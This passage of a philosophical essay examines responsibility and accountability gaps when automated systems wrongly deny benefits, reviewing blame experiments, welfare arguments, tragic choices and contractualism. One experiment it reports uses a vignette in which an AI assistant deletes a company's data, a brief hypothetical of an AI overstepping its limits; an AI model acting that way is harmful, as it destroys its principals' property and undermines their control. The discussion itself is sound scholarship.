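A legislature can close a gap in compensation with strict liability or an insurance fund, but Danaher thinks the retribution gap is much harder to close. He argues that people would only be tricking themselves into thinking they had found a culprit if they took their anger out on the robot, as the hotel owner in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers* does when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Early studies found that people held robots more responsible when the robots looked more human and explained less about what they were doing, so a manufacturer might design its robots to attract blame that the manufacturer deserves.

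Another proposal would make senior managers answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. As a warning, Danaher cites Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for crimes his soldiers committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he may not have known about the crimes.

A strict retributivist, who thinks people should be punished only because they deserve it, might see no gap here, since no guilty person has escaped punishment. Danaher accepts this but thinks the unmet desire to punish someone is still dangerous. People may pick a scapegoat, or lose respect for courts that can find no one to convict. He also sees an opportunity for reformers who want the law to be less retributive.

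Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, describes how people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres after the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. This looks like misdirected retaliation. Kraaijeveld argues that retributive feelings do not justify punishment. He adopts an evolutionary account in which anger developed because punishing people had useful effects, such as deterring them from doing harm again. On this account, the feeling that a punishment is right regardless of its effects is poor evidence that it is right. He concludes that people should learn to control these feelings, as they should control unconscious prejudice.

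The argument removes one reason for retribution but not all of them, because some philosophers defend retribution without relying on intuition alone. But the argument does limit what psychology can settle. If nine in ten people wanted the manager who bought the benefits model to go to prison, that would be evidence of their attitudes, and an inquiry would still have to find out what the manager had done.

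Anger can also lack a target even when there is no responsibility gap. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, imagines bystanders who see a self-driving car hurt someone and direct their anger at a driver who does not exist. Tollon thinks people have good reason to exempt the car from blame, and that AI does not undermine human responsibility. Yet people do not stop being angry when they learn that their anger is misdirected. The claimant might read in an official report that a manager was at fault and still feel dissatisfied, because she only ever spoke to the operator.

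Tollon considers whether machines could help by giving simple answers about why they did something. Such answers might satisfy people, but he warns that companies could use them to gloss over ethical problems in how they design their systems.

### Whether people want a culprit or a reason

Danaher predicted that people would look for someone to blame, but an early experiment suggests that they may want reasons more. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) drew on the records of real defendants in Broward County, Florida, where courts used a program called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. Each participant read eight cases, half involving a human and half an AI program. The human or program advised a judge about bail in one survey, with 200 people in the analysis, and made the decision in the other, with 194. Participants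 then rated their agreement, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), with statements including that the human or program should justify itself, take the blame or compensate those harmed.

People blamed the program about as much as the human, but they gave blame and compensation the lowest ratings for both. They agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify its actions. They expected this slightly more of human advisers than of AI advisers, by 0.17 points, but there was no significant difference between human and AI decision-makers.

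This fits Kiener's emphasis on answerability fairly well. But reading about a stranger's bail hearing is unlikely to make people as angry as losing their own income would. The participants were also younger and more liberal than Americans overall, and the statements did not let them blame the court or the company behind the program. Their answers show that they valued a justification, but expecting one from a program does not mean that the program can owe it to them.

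### When the driver and the car both make mistakes

Blame is less evenly divided when a person and a machine share a task. Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people in the United States about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver. When the main driver stayed on a deadly course and the backup also made a mistake by failing to swerve, they blamed humans more than machines.

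The table shows that difference on a 100-point scale. In the first three studies, the ratings combine blame with judgements of who caused the death.

| Study | Participants | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Four kinds of two-driver car | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Cars shared by a human and a machine | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between killing one person and five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Story written like a newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
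| 5. Repeat of study 4 with a nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

In the first study, a machine that was the main driver received a blame score of 68 when its backup was also a machine, but 57 for the same mistake when its backup was a human. This is experimental support for Elish's moral crumple zone, since adding a person reduced the blame on the technology.

Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too lenient with manufacturers for this reason, and suggest that governments set safety standards instead of leaving the matter to lawsuits. Such standards may be justified, but a difference of 2.6 points in the most representative sample is weak support for a prediction about juries. The difference was in the same direction in all five studies, but its size varied.

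Other research on cars is mixed. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) mentions a study in which people held occupants responsible even when the vehicle was fully automated, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee possible harm. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Franklin and others in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested.

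### Blame that moves to the victim

Courts cannot make an AI system pay, so jurors who blame one have to assign that blame to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four cases involving generative AI. In one case, an AI assistant deleted a company's data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person who used it and the system itself. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

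Of the 190 participants in this part of the analysis, 69 (36%) gave the system some fault in at least one case. Three of them began with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript but revised it very differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, revised | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, revised | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
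| Third juror, revised | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror gave the system's whole share to the company. The second increased everyone's share in proportion. The third shifted fault to the victim and the user, and reduced the company's share. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted her own share, she would receive $90,000 under the first division and $75,000 under the third. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, she would get nothing in either case, because any fault on her part would bar her claim.

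Blame moved to the victim or user in 73% of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI when measured against the first juror's approach, and in 27% when measured against the second's. The lower figure is better evidence of unfairness, since the second juror did not single anybody out. Even 27% may be too high, because some people may simply have changed their minds, and no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list to check for this.

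The experiment also cannot show that the company ought to have taken the AI's share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues offer that as a possible moral and legal position, based on the rule that employers pay for their employees' wrongs. They deliberately wrote two of their four cases so that the company did nothing to cause the harm, and a juror who gave it no extra fault in those cases may have been following the facts.

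### Less outrage at a prejudiced algorithm

People may also be less angry when a machine does the harm. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers because the screener of its applications rated women lower than men. Half the participants read that the screener was a human-resources specialist, and half that it was a self-learning algorithm.

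Among the 770 people in the analysis, outrage averaged 73.4 out of 100 for the specialist and 61.1 for the algorithm, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Participants thought the algorithm was less likely to be acting from prejudice, and this statistically accounted for the difference. An initial sample of 240 had not produced a significant result, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more people. The difference was smaller, at 0.26 standard deviations, in a related study of 1,503 people chosen to resemble the UK population.

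Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable if an algorithm had discriminated. That gives a company a reason to emphasise the algorithm's role. Doing so would be agency laundering, because the public's mistake about the algorithm's motives would protect the managers who chose it. But 61 out of 100 is still a lot of anger, so a company should not expect this to prevent public anger altogether.

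Later work has not consistently supported the explanation or its consequences. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reported four studies in which 1,252 participants thought an algorithm was *more* motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. One of its authors had led the earlier research.

The most relevant test for the benefits agency is a Dutch survey of 2,483 people, reported in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025). Respondents held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by staff. The survey does not directly replicate the earlier study, because it measured responsibility instead of outrage and concerned public services instead of hiring. But it suggests that a government cannot count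 on an algorithm to protect it from blame.

Buying an algorithm from an outside supplier might do more to make an agency look less responsible. The Dutch participants assigned more responsibility to the public body when it had developed the algorithm itself than when a supplier had.

### Letting a machine do the unpleasant part

If people are blamed less when a machine decides, they have a reason to hand unpleasant decisions to machines. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl reported a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. But in *Rage against the Machine* (2018), Gogoll and Uhl had found that people were reluctant to let machines perform tasks that affected others, and that observers viewed those who did rather critically. People may therefore disapprove of delegating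 to a machine, but delegating to one may still reduce punishment when the result is harmful.

In a larger project, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could have a machine report the rolls and set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, without having to tell it to lie, fewer than a fifth stayed fully honest.

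These participants faced no angry victim, so the experiment does not show that they were trying to escape other people's blame. More probably, a vague instruction made cheating easier on their own consciences. A manager who tells a supplier to "reduce overpayments" may find it similarly easy not to think about who will lose money. Experiments with dice cannot show whether managers buy such systems to avoid blame.

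### Choosing a person over a better machine

Many people will accept less accurate decisions in order to keep a human in charge, at least in some settings. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to choose between a human's forecasts of, for example, how well business students would do and a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it forecast more accurately than the human. In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

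People's objections to machines seem to depend on what the machines are used for. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often relied more on numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018) reported nine studies covering medicine, law, driving and war. People objected to machines making moral decisions even when the outcome was good, and limiting the machine to giving advice only partly reduced their objections.

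An explanation or a chance to object can make an automated decision seem fairer. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) that people considered human judges fairer than AI judges. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. The researchers thought these changes might eliminate the gap.

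Mireia Yurrita and colleagues separated the effects of several of these remedies in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), an experiment on loan applications with 267 participants. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a right to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. This result is discouraging for agencies that add a reviewer to reassure the public, though participants may have had sensible doubts about what the reviewer would do.

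Explanations do not always make people happier with a result. In a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining the outcome made some people think it fairer, but others thought it less fair because they could now see what was wrong with it. People consistently thought better of the outcome when the group could change it. If the benefits agency explained its matching rule, some claimants might trust it less, perhaps with good reason.

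There is less evidence on whether it helps to name a person who will answer for the decision. An overseer in an experiment is a poor substitute for a manager whom the claimant can phone and who can restart her payments. Fairness ratings would also not show whether the manager restarted the payments. An agency could improve its ratings by adding an appeal form to its website, and claimants would learn only later whether anyone read their appeals.

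## The argument that greater total welfare justifies the loss

The benefits agency could admit that it should have given the claimant an explanation and an apology, and still defend its model. Caseworkers also stopped payments wrongly, and if they did so more often than the model does, bringing them back would mean more people wrongly lose their payments.

The argument has three premises:

1. The system causes less harm overall than the people it replaced.
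2. Having someone to answer for a harm matters only because of its effects.
3. Losing those effects costs less than the harm the system prevents.

If institutions should do whatever produces the greatest total welfare, the agency should use the model even if some of the people it harms never get an answer. The premises come from different writers, some of whom would reject that conclusion.

Whether a system causes less harm is a question of fact, and the answer differs between systems. Australia's Robodebt scheme almost certainly did not cause less harm.

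### Responsibility as a way to influence people

The view that answerability matters only for its effects comes from forward-looking theories of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes two influential versions. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking whose motives a punishment or reward should act on. In 1961 J. J. C. Smart argued that blaming someone means judging her behaviour negatively and saying that she would have acted differently if given a motive to. On his account, any penalty should give her that motive next time.

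The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* adds that praise and blame help people decide whom to trust with which task. For example, a stingy person may be a good banker but a bad host.

Schlick and Smart wrote about blame and punishment, but their reasoning extends easily to explanations. By that reasoning, an official should answer the claimant if doing so would prevent mistakes, comfort her or do some other good.

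This theory would close many of the gaps that worry Matthias and Sparrow. After a false match that nobody could have foreseen, Schlick would look for the person whose motives could do most to prevent another one. There is usually such a person, for example the manager who can order more tests. But the theory may close gaps too easily. If punishing the helpline operator frightened everyone else into being careful, that would be a reason to punish him under the theory. Critics have strongly objected to this because in exceptional cases the theory can justify blaming someone known to be innocent. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace also objects that Smart leaves out the attitudes involved in blame, which are directed at a particular person for what she did.

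Some newer theories, such as Manuel Vargas's, justify the general practice of holding people responsible by how well it helps them become capable moral agents. A defender of such a theory could refuse to punish the operator, because people learn little from a practice that punishes the innocent. But if the value lies in the practice as a whole, the agency cannot measure the loss from abandoning it by adding up individual complaints.

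### Weapons that make fewer mistakes

The roboticist Ronald Arkin applies the welfare argument to war, holding that armies may use autonomous weapons if fewer people would die than with human soldiers. Simpson and Müller (2015) also defend such weapons in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, but they deny that fewer total deaths are enough to justify them.

They start with a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that a system ought to have, given its cost, its value and who bears the risk. Suppose engineers build a bridge properly and it collapses after rainfall expected only once in 300 years. Nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have used resources needed elsewhere. Similarly, a company may be justified in selling a malaria drug that makes one patient in 1,000 hallucinate. It is not to blame for those hallucinations, though it is still responsible for them and may owe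 the patient compensation. Likewise, an autonomous weapon that was as reliable as it ought to be could kill a civilian without anyone being to blame.

Simpson and Müller adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman to decide how reliable such a weapon should be. In the example, each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and a government can reduce the number of deaths in several ways.

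| Policy | Each person's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Raise the risk for a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Reduce everyone's risk unequally | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

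Raising the risk for a minority saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die so that others will be safer. Simpson and Müller think this is unjustifiable. They accept reducing everyone's risk unequally if no equal reduction could save as many lives, because everyone is safer than before. Autonomous weapons could have a similar effect, removing the risk to the soldiers they replace and reducing the risk to enemy civilians.

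They therefore require that the weapons endanger those civilians less than an all-human army would, and that the remaining risk be as low as technology allows. Arkin expects weapons to meet the first requirement, while the computer scientist Noel Sharkey has argued that they will not.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp likewise think the real problem is whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable, not whether there is someone to blame.

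Suppose caseworkers at the benefits agency wrongly deny 5% of valid claims, whatever the claimant's name. A model wrongly denies 12% of the 10,000 claimants with common names and 2% of the other 90,000, which makes 3,000 wrong denials, or 3% overall. The welfare argument favours the model, but Simpson and Müller's reasoning does not, because the model more than doubles the risk for people with common names. The agency would have to improve the matching before using the model. This would protect the claimant from the added risk, but it would not settle what the agency owes her if it still wrongly denies her claim.

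### Whether gaps make people careless

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, gives some support to the premise that losing answerability does little harm. He allows that responsibility gaps may exist but sees little reason to worry about them. The usual worry is that people will stop being careful if nobody can hold them responsible. Königs replies that a gap cannot excuse carelessness or malice. An engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify its dangers is to blame if it injures someone, even though she could not have predicted exactly what it would do. A gap can therefore arise only where everyone took proper care, so careless people still have to fear blame, claims for damages and punishment.

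Königs also rejects Sparrow's view that respect for enemies requires someone to be responsible for their deaths. He says that an army could show respect in other ways, such as building monuments, and that saving even one life matters more than sending a message of respect. But a dead soldier's family would not learn from a monument why the aircraft had fired.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, argues that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is. The disagreement with Königs is mostly about words. Königs defines a gap as a case where no one is responsible because of a system's autonomy, which leaves open whether the gap is bad. He notes that if gaps were bad by definition, he would simply claim that there are none.

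Champagne also argues that nobody can foresee or limit what a truly autonomous robot does, so once it is in use, its makers can say they did not cause its actions. That would be a serious problem for Königs if it were true of real systems. But engineers can test for types of failure without predicting every instance, and Champagne accepts that people can refuse to release a robot.

Königs does more damage to his argument by conceding that it may be hard to find out who was careless, or how much care a new technology requires. Suppose thorough testing would cost a contractor €100,000 and the penalty for skipping it is €1 million. A contractor that cares only about money will do the tests only if it thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being caught. If claimants cannot get explanations and the logs are incomplete, that chance may be much lower. Königs may be right that responsibility gaps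 in the strict sense do not encourage carelessness, but accountability gaps can, because the people at fault can expect to go undetected.

### What an unanswered mistake costs

Whether the welfare argument succeeds depends on how bad it is to get no answer. In an invented example, caseworkers would wrongly deny 5% of 100,000 valid claims, and an automated system would wrongly deny 3%. Each wrong denial reduces welfare by 1 unit, and getting no answer reduces it by a further *a* units.

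Suppose first that caseworkers answer everyone they wrongly refuse and the system answers nobody. The caseworkers' mistakes cost 5,000 units and the system's cost 3,000(1 + *a*), so automation does less harm when

3,000(1 + *a*) < 5,000

which means that *a* must be below about 0.67. If getting no answer is more than two-thirds as bad as the denial itself, the agency should keep its caseworkers.

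Few offices answer everyone, however. Suppose caseworkers answer 60% of the people they wrongly refuse and the system answers 10%. The caseworkers then leave 2,000 people without an answer and the system leaves 2,700, so automation does less harm when

3,000 + 2,700*a* < 5,000 + 2,000*a*

which is true when *a* is below about 2.86.

The system prevents 2,000 wrong denials in both cases. It leaves 3,000 more people without an answer than the caseworkers do in the first case, and 700 more in the second. Dividing 2,000 by each of those numbers gives the two limits. Most of the increase in the limit comes from the caseworkers' failure to answer everyone. If they answered 60% of people and the system answered nobody, the limit would be 2. If the system also answered a third of the people it wrongly denied, it would leave no more people unanswered than the caseworkers, and it would produce greater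 total welfare however large *a* was.

In this comparison, the worse an office treats people, the easier it is to justify replacing it. An agency could strengthen its case for automation by neglecting its helpline for a few years. The comparison also leaves out the option of using the system and paying people to answer for its mistakes. If they answered everyone, the total cost would fall to 3,000 units plus their salaries. The argument may show that a system is better than caseworkers, but it justifies leaving people without an answer only if answering them would cost more than it is worth.

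The size of *a* is hard to say and probably varies a great deal. For the claimant it was well above 1, because an answer in the first week could have restarted her payments before she borrowed from her sister or faced eviction.

So far the example has assumed constant error rates, but mistakes that nobody answers may also go uncorrected. If the agency retrains its model on past decisions, for instance, the model may learn from its wrong denials as if they were right. Suppose this raises the system's error rate by half a percentage point a year, while the caseworkers' rate stays at 5%. If *a* is 1 and the proportions of people who get answers stay at 10% and 60%, the costs are as follows.

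| Years since the system began | System's error rate | Annual cost of the system's mistakes | Annual cost of caseworkers' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 5,700 | 7,000 |
| 1 | 3.5% | 6,650 | 7,000 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 7,600 | 7,000 |
| 3 | 4.5% | 8,550 | 7,000 |
| 4 | 5.0% | 9,500 | 7,000 |

After four years the system is no more accurate than the caseworkers. It is already the worse choice by the second year, when it still makes fewer mistakes than they do but leaves many more people without an answer. A real system might not deteriorate like this, and a well-maintained one could improve, but an agency that measured accuracy only before buying the system would not know whether it had become better or worse.

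### Tragic choices and the moral remainder

Danaher defends some responsibility gaps for a different reason, which does not require machines to make fewer mistakes. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which a person's moral obligations conflict. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it has to let one of them die. Even if her choice is justified, it leaves a moral remainder, meaning something still owed or regretted.

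Danaher takes this idea from the philosophers Bernard Williams and Lisa Tessman. Williams contrasted conflicts of belief with conflicts of desire. A man who thinks he married on a Friday gives up that belief entirely when he learns it was a Saturday. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and chooses Aruba, he may still regret missing New York. Williams thought that moral conflicts were like conflicts of desire. Tessman adds that values such as freedom and well-being have no common scale, and that no person can replace another, so the doctor's duty to one patient does not cancel her duty to the other.

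A strict consequentialist would say that a doctor who saved the patient with more healthy years ahead did all she ought to have done, and so is left with no burden. Danaher replies that few reasonable people are so certain how to rank their values, and that this uncertainty is enough to leave them with one.

Danaher argues that people cope with this burden in three ways. Some convince themselves that the choice was not tragic, which he calls illusionism. This spares them distress and indecision, but only while they ignore the truth. Others delegate the choice, like two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field because they cannot agree on what would be fair. Delegating can move the distress to someone else, and people who always do it may lose the ability to make moral judgements. A third group makes the choice and accepts the burden, which Danaher calls responsibilisation. This can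 develop their character, but it exposes them to guilt and sometimes to unfair blame.

Delegating a choice to a machine causes less suffering than delegating it to a person, because the machine can make the choice without suffering over it. But much of that benefit is lost if people then trace the result back to a human being and blame her. Danaher argues that to keep the benefit, society has to accept that nobody is responsible for some of these choices and, in particular, stop expecting someone to take them on as a duty.

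He limits the argument to tragic choices and to reliable systems that take account of the moral trade-offs. He adds that people should still make enough difficult decisions themselves to keep their judgement in practice, and that if machines could suffer over their choices, delegating to them would no longer result in less suffering.

The false match was not a tragic choice, because the claimant was entitled to her money and paying her would not have sacrificed anyone else's claim. Deciding how many wrong denials to accept in order to catch more fraud might be a tragic choice. Danaher's argument could perhaps protect officials from blame for that decision, but not for failing to check her file.

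One of his examples is the people who review disturbing posts for Facebook. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar who reviewed his paper for Jotwell in 2022, suggests that similar arguments apply to drone operators and people who review police body-camera footage, though she expects to keep arguing for closing accountability gaps. Much of the Facebook reviewers' distress comes from having to watch material that a machine could review instead, while a named manager answered for the rules about what to remove. Automation can therefore spare them this distress without creating a gap.

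### Objections to delegating tragic choices

Danaher agrees that lotteries can replace machines in some evenly balanced cases. Three sailors on a raft that can carry only two, for example, could draw lots. But a health service dividing money among hospitals would want a method that takes into account the many unequal considerations involved.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that people can delegate responsibility to machines. In his view, hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget chose that method, so they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided the money themselves. Danaher answers that choosing an arbitrator is a separate act from the arbitrator's ruling, and can be blameless even if the ruling is not. He also thinks that people who appreciate how tragic such choices are should be slower to blame anyone for delegating them, and that perhaps nobody should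 be held responsible for a tragic choice.

That last reply weakens the case for using a machine. If nobody should blame the doctor for her choice, people could stop blaming her without automating anything. A machine might still spare her some guilt, but that is a smaller benefit. The reply also addresses blame more than explanation. The family of the patient who died might accept that nobody was to blame and still want to know how the hospital chose.

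Another worry is that companies will use tragic choices as an excuse for agency laundering, which Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) consider a distinct moral wrong. Danaher thinks there is nothing wrong with avoiding responsibility that nobody ought to bear, but he accepts that dishonest people could call an ordinary choice tragic. He therefore wants organisations to discuss openly whether a choice is tragic, and whether the benefits of delegating it outweigh the loss of human agency, before they delegate it. If serious unexpected harm follows, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims without making any individual liable.

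Machines may also make tragic choices harder to ignore, because programmers have to specify the trade-offs. Risk scores in American courts, such as those from COMPAS, are the usual example. Suppose a program assesses two groups of 100 defendants each, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders it labels high-risk | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
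| People labelled high-risk who do reoffend | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Non-reoffenders it wrongly labels high-risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The program is equally accurate for both groups by the first two measures, but an innocent person in the first group is four times as likely to get a high-risk label. Equalising that likelihood would make the groups unequal on at least one of the other measures, unless the program stopped wrongly labelling anyone high-risk. A judge might never notice such a conflict in her own decisions, and some defenders of algorithms think it is an advantage that algorithms expose the conflict.

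Danaher concedes that machines can have this effect, but says designers can avoid it by making a system opaque, so that nobody can see how it weighs the considerations. This is the least convincing of his replies. He wants people to delegate only to systems they are confident will deal with the moral trade-offs, and it is hard to see how they could be confident about trade-offs that the designers had hidden. Opacity would also make it much harder for a defendant to contest his score.

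Danaher admits that choosing how to cope with tragic choices is itself a tragic choice, so delegation leaves a remainder too. But a remainder can include an obligation to someone else as well as the doctor's regret. If the hospital owes an explanation to the family of the patient it did not save, giving the decision to a machine may relieve the doctor, but the hospital still owes the family that explanation.

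Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) argue that gaps can have some value even when no choice is tragic and nobody feels burdened. They imagine a government that can use either officials or an equally accurate AI system to decide claims for financial aid. If an official wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant loses money and the official is responsible for wrongdoing. They think being responsible is bad for the official even if no one ever finds out. To support this, they describe a fight between two girls, one of whom attacked the other without justification. A parent of one girl would hope her daughter was not the attacker, even if nobody could ever discover who was.

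They claim only that this is one reason in favour of gaps, and that other reasons may outweigh it. It seems a weak reason in the claimant's case. Caseworkers' errors are often honest mistakes, and it would be strange to ask her to go without an answer so that an official's life could go slightly better.

### What a consequentialist can say for answers

Someone who cares only about total welfare still has good reasons to want officials to answer for mistakes. One is deterrence, since a contractor that expects questions about its testing is more likely to do the tests. Simpson and Müller suggest that the law might hold people liable for every wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon, even though morality does not require perfect reliability, because this could prevent more deaths. But deterrence depends on who is penalized and for what. Penalizing the helpline operator would not improve the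 model, and heavy penalties for honest mistakes could encourage officials to hide them.

Answering people also helps an agency discover its errors. The claimant knew that the earnings in her file were not hers, and an official who looked into her complaint could have found everyone else the model had confused with someone of the same name. Audits can find some of these errors without anyone speaking to a claimant. But an agency would have to recheck thousands of valid claims to reliably distinguish an error rate of 3.5% from one of 3%, and its auditors might miss a false match if they relied on the same faulty records.

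Trust may matter even more. If word spreads that nobody at the agency ever answers, some people who need help may not apply. If this deterred 2,000 eligible people, it would cancel out the benefit of preventing 2,000 wrong denials, assuming that missing out is as bad as being refused. The system's error rate would not include these people, because they never applied.

These benefits could well be large enough to defeat the welfare argument in many offices. But relying on them makes the case for answering the claimant depend on what the answer achieves. If audits found the errors, fines kept the contractor careful and advertising kept people applying, the agency would have to phone her back only if the call did more good than anything else the official could do with those ten minutes.

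## The claims of the individuals who are left without an answer

The claimant could reply that the official owes her the phone call, and that other people's gains do not cancel that obligation. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected more generally that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A woman can sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health later, because she gets the benefit herself. But when a society sets one person's loss against another's gain, the person who loses gets nothing in return. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) quotes C. S. Lewis on the same point: if two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody in the room has twice the pain.

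The benefits example shows how a total can hide people. Automation reduces wrong denials from 5% to 3% of 100,000 valid claims, which sounds as if 2,000 people gain and nobody loses. But if the caseworkers and the system make their mistakes independently, the claims divide like this:

| | System accepts | System wrongly denies |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers accept | 92,150 | 2,850 |
| Caseworkers wrongly deny | 4,850 | 150 |

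The system spares 4,850 people a wrong denial, but it wrongly denies 2,850 others whose claims caseworkers would have approved. The claimant is probably one of the 2,850, because a caseworker reading her file might well have noticed that the earnings were not hers.

### Whether anyone could reasonably reject the system

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is the best-known attempt to judge policies without adding up gains and losses. On his view, an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, sets out two restrictions on what counts as a reasonable objection. People can object only for reasons that concern an individual, so a crowd cannot pool its complaints. And a person cannot reasonably reject a principle for burdening her if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Under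 these restrictions, it would be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because none of the ten million has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

The test is harder to apply when nobody knows in advance who will suffer. Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects before the outcome is known, and ex post contractualists compare how people will actually fare.

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view. In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless the government vaccinates them. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 would probably die. An ex post contractualist would choose the paralysing vaccine, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child who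 cannot use one leg. Frick argues that a guardian who cared only about one particular child would choose the second vaccine, and so would the guardian of every other child. If the government chose it too, it could tell each guardian that it had done what was best for her child.

The benefits agency could similarly argue that no claimant can complain, because the system cuts everyone's risk of a wrong denial from 5% to 3%. But this argument ignores the value of an answer. Suppose caseworkers answer everyone they wrongly refuse and the system answers nobody. Each claimant's expected loss is then 0.05 units with caseworkers and 0.03(1 + *a*) with the system, where *a* is the extra loss from getting no answer. The system is better for each claimant only if *a* is below about 0.67, the same limit that the welfare argument gave. When everyone faces the same risks, each person's expected loss is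 the total divided by the number of people, so the ex ante view gives individuals no more protection than adding up welfare does.

Expected losses may also be the wrong measure for some people. A claimant with no savings could reasonably prefer a 5% risk of a mistake that someone will correct over a 3% risk of one that nobody will correct. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, argues more generally that people differ in their attitudes to risk, so some could reasonably reject the levels of risk that the ex ante approach allows.

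On the ex post view, each of the 2,850 new victims can complain. But if the agency kept its caseworkers, 4,850 others could make the same complaint. Scanlon lets numbers break a tie between equally strong complaints, so the ex post view would also favour the system if answers did not matter. If they do matter, a wrong denial is worse without an answer, so the strongest complaint is against the system. On a strict reading, the agency would then have to keep its caseworkers however few mistakes the system made.

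Such strictness is a familiar problem for the ex post view. As Endörfer notes, the view seems to forbid air travel, because falling debris will eventually injure someone who never flies. Endörfer proposes compensation. Suppose that a piece of an aircraft severs the arm of Jeb, an Amish farmer, and that $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. Flying becomes acceptable on the ex post view if Jeb gets the money. But if his risk was one in a million, then on the ex ante view it would be just as acceptable to pay 50 cents in advance to everyone who lives under a flight path. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb after the accident that he had already received his 50 cents.

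Defenders of the ex ante view could say that people have a separate duty to help Jeb. Endörfer replies that if this duty required enough help to make up for the lost arm, the ex post view would permit flying too, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage.

An agency that sent every claimant a leaflet about how its model works but refused to discuss individual mistakes would be doing something similar to paying the 50 cents. The leaflet might slightly improve everyone's prospects, but it would not help the claimant who wants to know whose earnings are in her file. Endörfer's version of the ex post view would let the agency use the system if the agency answered and repaid the people it harmed. This demand is more sensible than a ban and gives the agency a reason to spend money on the people who lose.

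### When the agency could find out who will lose

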